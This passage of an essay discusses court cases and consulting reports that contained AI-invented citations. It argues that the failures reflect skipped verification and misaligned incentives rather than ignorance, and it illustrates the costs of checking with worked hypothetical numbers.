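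The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, and it had passed 500 cases by November 2025. Many involve people who represented themselves and may not have known how to look up a case, but others involve lawyers, who routinely look up cases in their work.

Some of the lawyers' failures came from a lack of knowledge. One of the lawyers behind the well-known brief with six invented citations told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make things up, and a one-line warning might have been enough for him. That excuse has become less plausible as more lawyers have made the news for similar failures. Deloitte's consultants, too, presumably knew how to check whether a reference existed.

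Howell nevertheless argues that education, not regulation, is the best remedy for such risks. Education would help people who don't know that AI invents sources. But Howell's two examples are a large consulting firm and a lawyer, who both already had the skills to check. These examples fit at least as well with the view that people skip checks they could make.

These cases also can't show how often checking fails, because errors caught in time leave no public record. Imagine two law firms that each end up in the news for five invented citations. The first firm's AI drafts contained 50, and its lawyers removed 45 of them. The second firm's AI drafts contained only those five, and nobody checked them. The public record is the same for both firms, although the first caught 90% of its errors. If the first firm then trained its staff and caught 48 of the next 50, only its internal records could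 show the improvement.

The kinds of error that become public are also unrepresentative. Anyone can show that an invented case doesn't exist by searching for it. A brief that misstates what the judge decided in a real case is much harder to expose, since a reader has to know the law or study the judgment. Omissions may be harder still. If a clerk's letter leaves out an allowance, the error may never become public, because the claimant doesn't know what was missing.

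### Who pays for a check

Checking takes time, and it can be hard to know when to stop. The cognitive engineer Karen Feigh, quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), calls this the "verification burden". Writers usually know when their own work is finished, but a checker has to decide what to examine without knowing whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. A clerk who has checked the deadline and the claimant's name in a letter could go on to check the address, the sums, the rule and anything the letter might have left out. A general course gives the clerk little help in deciding when to stop.

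The person who saves time by not checking is often not the person who loses by it. Scott, in *The Workslop Crisis*, cites research by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University on "workslop", meaning AI-produced work that looks professional but has too little substance to be useful. About 40% of American workers had received some, and each piece cost a colleague around two hours. (Scott writes for Workday, which sells software for managing staff.)

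Suppose ten minutes of checking by the sender would have prevented the problem. Twelve checks take two hours, the time one bad item wastes, so checking everything would save the organisation time if more than one item in 12 was bad. The sender would gain nothing from checking unless somebody traced the bad item back to them. All the numbers except the two hours are invented, and no sender would catch every bad item. But the same reasoning applies to the clerk's letters, where the loss falls on a claimant outside the office.

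None of this proves that time and incentives caused the failures at Deloitte or in the courts. Nobody tested those causes experimentally, and rewards and accountability had mixed effects in the laboratory. Some lawyers still file invented cases despite the risk of sanctions. They may worry less about a penalty that seems unlikely on any given day than about a deadline that afternoon.
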